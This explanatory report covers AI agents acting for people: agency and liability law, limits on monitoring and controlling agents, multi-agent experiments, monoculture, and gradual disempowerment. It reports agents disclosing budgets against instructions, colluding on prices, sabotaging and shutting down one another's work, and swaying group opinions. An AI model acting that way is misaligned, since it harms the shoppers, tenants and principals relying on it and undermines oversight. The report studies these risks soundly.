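*Apparent authority* protects the shop if it reasonably believes the AI agent has authority and this belief comes from something the buyer did. The buyer connected the agent to his account and card, and $900 is less than the usual price, so the shop had no reason to be suspicious. He would probably have to pay. If the shop thought it was dealing with the buyer himself, a similar rule in the Restatement stops him from relying on limits on the agent's authority that he kept secret. This rule could matter a lot, because few AI agents disclose whom they act for.

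The answer changes if the buyer's AI agent told the shop that it could spend only $500, because the shop then couldn't reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $900. Many of the AI agents in the study revealed their budgets, although they were instructed not to unless necessary. Courts may also come to expect shops to check more when they know they are dealing with AI agents. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* points out that shops used to treat a click by a logged-in customer as authorised, and that AI agents weaken the link between the click and the customer.

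*Ratification* means approving an unauthorised deal afterwards. If the buyer learns the price and uses the phone anyway, he ratifies the deal and has to pay $900. He can't keep the phone and pay only $500, because he must accept the whole deal or none of it. If he promptly offers to send the phone back, he hasn't ratified the deal, and the other rules decide whether the shop has to take it back.

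A court can also cancel a contract because of a *mistake*. If only one side was mistaken, it usually has to show that the mistake was about something basic and that the other side had reason to know of it. Paying $900 for a $1,000 phone doesn't look like a mistake, so the buyer would have to pay unless the shop knew about his limit. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a separate rule for someone who mistakenly orders 1,000 of something instead of 100 from a firm's software and gets no chance to correct the error. But the drafters meant this rule for human errors, so it probably wouldn't help a person whose own AI agent made the error.

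| Rule | If the shop didn't know about the $500 limit | If the shop knew |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The buyer owes nothing under this rule alone | The buyer owes nothing under this rule alone |
| Apparent authority | The buyer pays $900 | The buyer owes nothing |
| Ratification, if he keeps the phone | The buyer pays $900 | The buyer pays $900 |
| Mistake | The buyer pays $900 | The buyer can probably return the phone and pay nothing |

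A court that treated the AI agent as a tool would skip the questions about authority and consider only mistake and whether he kept the phone. It would usually reach the same result, so for an ordinary purchase like this one, the choice between the two approaches matters less than what the shop knew.

If the buyer has to pay, how much he has lost is debatable. A court might say that he got a bargain because the phone usually costs $1,000, but he might reply that he now can't pay his rent.

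### A chatbot and two trading programs

At least one company has tried to blame its software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Desai and Riedl quote the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

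A furniture dealer whose AI agent described veneer as solid oak could lose for the same reason. The woman who sold her desk is harder to accuse of carelessness, and on Ludwig's account she didn't assert that it was oak. But under American contract law an innocent false statement can undo a sale if it was important to the buyer, so her buyer could probably return the desk and get his $52 back.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a harder case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), because software made the trades on both sides. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote about 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, whenever it had too little market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's exchange cut off the data. The exchange's software, which was closing out other customers' positions, bought ether from B2C2 at around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and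 B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. Since a program doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense, the majority considered what its programmer knew. They found that he hadn't set the price to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He concluded that a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

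### Claims against the provider

A buyer who has to pay $900 may want to recover the extra $400 from the provider, but the provider's terms of service will probably make that difficult. Desai and Riedl expect providers to disclaim perfect performance, as software companies do now. Businesses have a similar problem. The law firm Clifford Chance warns in *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) that many businesses use AI agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software, and may be carrying more of the risk than they realise.

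Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps plaintiffs against companies that would otherwise repeat Air Canada's argument. But it doesn't create a new claim, and a provider can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else caused the harm.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost private data, not for purely financial losses. A family might be compensated if a defective AI agent deleted its photographs, but the buyer of the phone wouldn't recover his $400.

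American plaintiffs are also trying to make AI companies directly liable. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has used product liability arguments in a lawsuit against OpenAI. It also describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent and that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. Since Workday is a company, this theory doesn't require treating software as a person.

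A court could apply the same idea to shopping. The provider would legally be the buyer's agent, with the software as its tool, and would owe him loyalty and reasonable care. He could then sue the provider over the phone, or over a secret deal it made with a seller. Most providers' terms would presumably deny this relationship, so he might need help from legislators. Still, this seems a better fit than treating the AI agent as his legal agent, because a provider can make promises, hold insurance and pay.

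### Kolt's doubts about the usual remedies

Even if the law of agency could apply to AI agents, it might not control them well. Kolt uses it to work out what could go wrong with them, though he doesn't propose applying it to them directly. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, work poorly on software.

A commission encourages a human agent to try harder, but an AI agent has no use for money. Developers could perhaps train it to want its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency was meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and that incentives do little to fix incompetence. The AI agent that spent $900, for example, probably made a mistake rather than trying to help the shop.

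Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work faster than people can follow, and because people use them partly to avoid doing the work themselves. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail too. Enforcement is also difficult, because dismissal, lawsuits and a bad reputation may deter a human agent but don't deter an AI agent by default. A business that relies on an AI agent may also find it expensive to switch off.

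Desai and Riedl agree that software doesn't respond to penalties as people do, but they think engineering can often take the place of penalties. A human agent can ignore an instruction to report back, but developers can build software that has little ability to ignore one. An AI agent also has to buy things through the systems of shops and card companies, which can refuse a purchase. If the buyer had given his AI agent a card with a $500 limit, the $900 purchase would have failed.

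This reply works well for spending limits but less well for judgement. In the phone study, some AI agents with budgets above the list price paid more than the list price, and a spending limit wouldn't have stopped them. A card company also can't tell whether a trip to Bora Bora includes enough "cool experiences".

Another reply to Kolt is that penalties can still work on the people and companies behind an AI agent, and he largely accepts this. He would make liability depend on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to put it right. He also warns against a rule that makes users liable only to the extent that they control their AI agents, because careless users would then have a reason to control them less.

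Providers are often well placed to bear the loss, as the figures from the phone study show. If every over-budget deal cost the buyer $400, he would lose an average of $47 per negotiation with the worst model in the study and about $1.44 with the best. A provider could measure this difference and reduce it, but a buyer who shops for a phone every few years would hardly notice it. But if providers had to refund every purchase that a customer regretted, many customers would claim to have set a lower limit than they did.

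### Should AI agents have legal status?

Some scholars would change the law so that software could be a legal agent. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this status would serve less to give programs rights than to protect the people who use or deal with them. Courts could then apply well-developed rules about authority directly instead of by analogy.

Judging by the phone dispute, giving AI agents legal status would achieve little, because courts can already reach sensible results with existing rules. It would matter more if the AI agent also had a fund or insurance to pay the $400. But its user or provider would have to provide the money, and legislators could require them to buy insurance without changing the software's legal status.

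Desai and Riedl share Timaite and Castelle's worry that companies could use software with legal personhood to avoid liability. Suppose a provider put $10,000 into an AI agent's fund and the agent then caused $1 million in losses. If the victims could claim only against the fund, they would recover 1% of their losses. Legislators could require larger funds, but they would have to guess how much damage each AI agent might do.

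### Deals that nobody read

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, as under section 14, automated systems can make valid contracts. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a system's actions count as those of the party using it, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

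It is fairly well settled that two AI agents can make a binding contract, and that the people or firms behind them have to answer for it. The law is much less settled on what each side "knew" if nobody read the messages. Suppose the shop also uses an AI agent, and the buyer's agent writes that its limit is $500, then accepts $900 ten messages later. Nobody at the shop sees the conversation.

Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a court would look for a person whose knowledge counts. Neither the engineers who trained the model nor the manager who told the shop's AI agent what to charge had ever heard of this buyer, so the shop would seem not to have known about the limit, and the buyer would have to pay. Lord Mance's approach favours the buyer, because a reasonable trader who read the messages would have noticed the problem. Under UNCITRAL's rule, the result would depend on whether the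 shop should have known what was in its own records. The *Quoine* majority were discussing programs that always respond the same way to the same inputs, so later courts may decide that their reasoning doesn't extend to current AI agents.

The law of agency generally treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learned while doing the job, if it matters to the job. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the shop would count as knowing the buyer's limit, and the buyer could probably cancel. A large shop might object that it would be treated as knowing the contents of a million conversations a day. But it could tell its AI agent to stop when a customer's messages contradict each other, and without some such rule it would profit from not checking what customers had told its agent.

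Agency law is also hard to apply when one AI agent appoints another. Under the Restatement, as on Ludwig's account, an agent needs authority to appoint another. The first agent is then responsible to the principal for what the second does, but an AI agent can't bear that responsibility. If the last AI agent in the piano chain sells the piano for $50, either the owner has to accept a price he would have refused or a buyer who did nothing wrong has to give the piano back. A court could ask what the buyer reasonably believed, but he may have used an AI agent too and never formed any belief about who was selling.

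## What happens when very many AI agents interact?

When an AI agent sells a piano too cheaply, a court can trace the sale to a few people. If ten thousand AI agents sell used furniture in one city, their dealings also produce a going price, a usual discount and a custom about who pays for delivery, though nobody using the agents asked for any of these. Most of the evidence on such effects comes from experiments with three to a few hundred agents, so applying it to millions is partly guesswork.

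### How AI agents settle on a convention

A convention is an arbitrary habit that a group shares, such as shaking hands. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether copies of a language model would develop one by themselves. In each trial, 24 AI agents met in random pairs, and each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

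With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

The groups settled on some letters far more often than others, only partly because of the models' initial preferences. In a simpler version with just Q and M, AI agents with no memory chose each letter about half the time, but the groups still favoured one of them. The bias came from how the AI agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. An unbiased agent would have chosen Q just as often with the letters swapped, but these agents did so only 45% of the time. A developer who tested one AI agent before it had met any others would miss this bias.

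Flint Ashery and colleagues then added AI agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to make all the others switch to it ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In one model's groups, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any such push. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%, but AI agents seem to have no typical threshold.

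Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models had probably read about such games in training and were repeating a known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that, when asked about the game, the models answered as if they were playing against a single partner. The best strategy against one partner is to stick with the first letter that matches, but if every pair did that, the group would never agree. This answers the objection well as far as the group's agreement is concerned, but it doesn't rule out that training made the models unusually ready to go along with others.

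Letters are also meaningless, so it costs an AI agent nothing to give one up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions instead, with nine models. They repeatedly picked one AI agent from a group of 50, told it what all the others thought, and asked for its own view. One formula fitted nearly all the results:

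*P* = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

*P* is the probability that the AI agent picks the first opinion. *m* is that opinion's lead in the group, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does). *h* is the model's own leaning, and *β* is how strongly the majority influences the agent. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an AI agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If only 10% of the group holds that opinion, the agent picks it just 8% of the time, so support shrinks further and the group stays with the second opinion, even though its members lean towards the first. If *h* were 0.4, an agent in a group with the same 10% support would pick the first opinion 17% of the time, and the group would gradually switch to it.

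A group can get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. On one question, 35 AI agents that never changed their opinion converted a group of 50, which kept its new view after they had left. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile AI agents could do this, but 35 is a large number relative to 50. Their AI agents had no task and no facts to consider, only everyone else's opinion. A bargaining AI agent usually sees only a few counterparts and has a limit to respect, which should make it harder to sway.

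*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the strength and form of such biases also change with the number of AI agents, so a provider can't test 20 agents and assume that 20,000 will behave the same way.

### Groups of Claude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August, gave groups of Claude agents more realistic work.

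| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 45 AI agents search 15 software projects for security flaws | They found 266, against 21 for AI agents working separately |
| Groups build a computer game together | The games were bad. Older models' changes clashed, and most newer models avoided clashes by hardly sharing any work |
| AI agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity | In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs |
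| Three to eight sellers set prices | They colluded |
| Four AI agents each hold facts that the others need | Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models 17–36%. A single AI agent with all the facts was right nearly every time |
| Three AI agents must each rewrite the same program in a different language | They sabotaged one another |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because the group used about four times as much computing as the separate AI agents and searched in more places. Where both searched the same code, they found flaws at a similar rate. But the two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so it was worth doing both.

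Several of the failures came from AI agents behaving alike. Of 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In the job system, each agent came up with the same tactic of repeating its request many times a second. This would get a job through sooner if only one agent did it, but when they all did, hardly any jobs got through.

The pricing result matters most for shoppers. Every seller paid the same wholesale price, and each AI agent was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because competition can also push prices together. If the wholesale price is $10, three sellers who all charge $10.01 are competing,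 but three who all charge $15 probably aren't. A shopkeeper who told his AI agent only to make money could end up in a price-fixing ring without knowing it.

In the sabotage experiment, the AI agents didn't know at first that the others existed, and they soon took the clashing changes for deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out and wrote programs to shut down one another's work. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one AI agent had won by force. Most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Such conflicts could also happen outside a laboratory, because two principals can easily give incompatible instructions without knowing it.

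All the AI agents in a group ran on Claude, usually with nearly the same instructions. Anthropic expects AI agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and providers, but still less than people do.

### When everyone relies on the same model

AI agents that never interact can also produce a result nobody chose if enough people use the same agent. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. One danger is that a single fault does damage everywhere at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even if nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than anyone's own judgement.

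In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same candidates. Suppose there are three candidates and only one can do the job. A firm that judges for itself ranks her first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. A shared AI agent ranks her first 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm judges for itself | The other firm uses the AI agent |
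|---|---|---|
| This firm judges for itself | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| This firm uses the AI agent | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the AI agent whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring her, slightly less than if both had judged for themselves. If the AI agent wrongly ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm that judged for itself might still have hired her.

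The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the AI agent is much better. At 70% accuracy, she gets one of the jobs 85% of the time, compared with 81% when both firms judge for themselves.

Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden point out that people judging separately also make the same errors. Many recruiters, for example, underrate people with foreign accents. Competition limits the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm misses. A single system could also average many different assessments, which worked best in their simulations. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

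Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be left without one no matter how firms choose. That is right for one round of hiring, but it is less reassuring if the same model ranks the same people every year, because the same ten could miss out each time.

They give more weight to the objection that a monoculture explores too little. Suppose a new furniture maker has no reviews, and the most popular AI agent avoids products without reviews. Hardly anyone will buy its desks, so it will never get any reviews. Human shoppers vary more, so a few would take the risk.

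*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI shopping agents concentrate purchases on a few products, and that updating a model can substantially shift market shares. The new furniture maker could therefore suddenly gain or lose most of its customers after an update, even if its desks stayed the same.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list conditions that determine how alike people's choices become, including the number of providers, how similar their models are, how far they personalise their answers, and how many people follow them. A mix of models would help keep choices varied. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave very different market shares to the same products. But Muse already dominates AI agent traffic, so the mix is limited for now. Personalisation could add more variety than a mix of models, if AI agents learn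 enough about the people they act for to choose differently for each of them.

### Many hands

Suppose 300 landlords in a city each let an AI agent set the rent and tell it to earn as much as it can. The agents match one another's rents, as the sellers did in Anthropic's experiment, and rents rise by 8%. A tenant who has to move out is harmed, but each landlord contributed very little to the harm, and none of them planned it.

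The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. AI agents add contributors that may not be able to bear any responsibility. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that when AI agents learn from one another, it becomes harder to trace where an error began. Blaming an individual usually requires that they had control and knowledge, and any one landlord has little of either.

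Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, offered a different way to think about such cases in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy finds a smaller one, far enough out that she needs a car to get to work, but she can't afford the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance. She may become homeless although nobody has broken a law or treated her especially badly, which Young called structural injustice.

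She argued that everyone who takes part in the processes behind such an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility concerns the future and doesn't imply guilt. People meet it by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and how easily they can organise.

In the rent example, the providers have the most power, because they can test groups of AI agents and train them not to match prices. The landlords benefit. The tenants have the strongest interest in change, and a tenants' union or the city council could organise it. Identifying these roles is more useful than looking for a guilty landlord, because there probably isn't one.

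The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's book, that people who keep neglecting a responsibility eventually deserve blame for it. That seems right, and it applies well to providers. A company that had never seen AI agents collude could call high rents an unforeseen result of many people's choices, but that excuse is much weaker after August 2026. A provider that knows its AI agents tend to fix prices and sells the agents to landlords anyway is careless in the ordinary sense, which we can say without a theory of structural injustice.

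### Separate markets for AI agents

Some results will still surprise everyone, so it may help to limit how far they spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts markets among AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they grew on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Anthropic's staff market was designed and permeable, since real bicycles changed hands. Its three parallel copies, whose deals nobody honoured, were designed and impermeable. AI agents shopping on the open web form a market that grew on its own and is almost completely permeable. The paper expects this kind of market to become the norm unless people act.

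The main reason to seal a market fully or partly is to stop a crash among AI agents from reaching people's savings and supplies. A city could, for example, have AI agents negotiate rents with play money and check whether they collude before letting them sign leases. *Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes auctions in which AI agents bid for scarce resources with equal budgets, and markets organised around a common goal. Equal budgets would prevent the rich from outbidding everyone, although some people would still have better AI agents.

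A sealed market is also less useful, because people want AI agents that can buy real things. A firm that moved its AI agents into one while its rivals stayed outside would lose business, so firms would have to move together or a government would have to require them to. *Virtual Agent Economies* recognises this coordination problem. Partial measures, such as limits on how fast AI agents can trade or how much they can spend in a day, seem more realistic than sealing the market completely.

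### AI representatives in politics

Politics already has ways to make joint decisions deliberately, but most people have little time for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. The researchers asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI policy priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person did this in three ways, on different topics.

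| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other citizens | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview, after which an AI agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People liked speaking for themselves best, having a representative second, and giving their views to a single AI least. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the first and last of these, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire. On the simple ratings in the table, representatives closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

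Participants generally thought their AI agent had represented them accurately, but one felt it had been "steamrolled" and another felt they had "no agency in the discussion". People also changed their own views slightly more when they took part directly, and those who send an agent instead miss arguments that might have persuaded them.

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates in which AI agents represented invented citizens. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its citizen's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific figures or spoke later. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A citizen could therefore gain influence without a better argument. If everyone used these tactics, the advantage might cancel out, but the debates would become longer and less friendly. In the main study, 80%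 of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

In earlier trials, AI agents only had to write a policy statement, and they agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 debates. Anthis and colleagues then switched to budgets because a budget forces people to give something up. The quick agreement may just mean that the statements were vague, but it also fits the conformity in the other experiments.

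The study is decent evidence that people will accept an AI representative in a low-stakes consultation. It is much weaker evidence about real politics, because the budgets had no effect on anyone and even the "direct" discussion involved no other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans.

### Cheap bargaining and participation

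AI agents might help people settle many shared problems that now go unsettled because talking takes too long. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may search with less effort and know more about what is on offer, which would sharpen competition between sellers. Agents could also help settle disputes between neighbours. Suppose late-night music is worth $600 a week to a bar, and each of its 40 neighbours would pay $20 a week for quiet. Together they would pay $800, so both sides could gain if the neighbours paid the bar to stop the music. People rarely make such deals, because nobody wants to spend their evenings collecting money from 39 others. Their AI agents might be able to arrange one within hours.

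Even if bargaining took no time, each neighbour would do best to say that the music doesn't bother her and let the others pay. If 11 of the 40 did this, the rest would offer only $580 and the deal would fail. An AI agent told to get a good price has a strong reason to try it. The neighbours might also ask why they should have to pay for quiet at all, and faster bargaining doesn't settle that question.

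Making participation easy has a similar weakness. Politicians notice a march partly because thousands of people gave up a day for it. If AI agents can send a ministry two million thoughtful comments in an afternoon, the ministry will learn very little from the number of comments and will probably have another AI summarise them. Still, agents could help people who work nights or don't write well to comment on matters they now miss entirely, which would be a real gain if the ministry paid attention.

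### Would institutions still need people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that institutions will stay responsive to people. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax AI companies' profits instead and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

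This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. Companies that grow rich from AI then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues say people might stay well off for a long time while their influence shrinks. They also think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence, much as a group of AI agents can behave badly even when each agent behaves well.

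Both arguments could be right. AI representatives would make it easier for people to express their views, while Kulveit and colleagues ask whether anyone would still have a reason to listen. A citizen could be represented well by an AI agent in every public consultation and still have less influence than her grandmother did, because her grandmother's employer and government needed her work.

One objection is that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies, largely because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still represents its citizens, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. Many states that weren't democracies when they found oil have stayed undemocratic. These cases suggest that strong political rights can survive when a state needs its people less, but that people should secure them beforehand.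 Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children and Norway still needs workers, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different weak point in accounts of gradual disempowerment, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But people who are losing their jobs and influence may strike, vote for restrictions or stop cooperating while they still can. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that competition and lobbying would wear down such resistance, but this is a prediction about politics and could easily be wrong in some countries.

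The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what could happen than as a forecast of when. Researchers could look for early signs in public consultations by recording how often a government changes a proposal after hearing objections. They could then see whether this happens less often as AI agents submit more of the comments and taxes on wages pay for less of the budget. If a government had to publish its reasons for rejecting the most common objections, citizens could check this for themselves.
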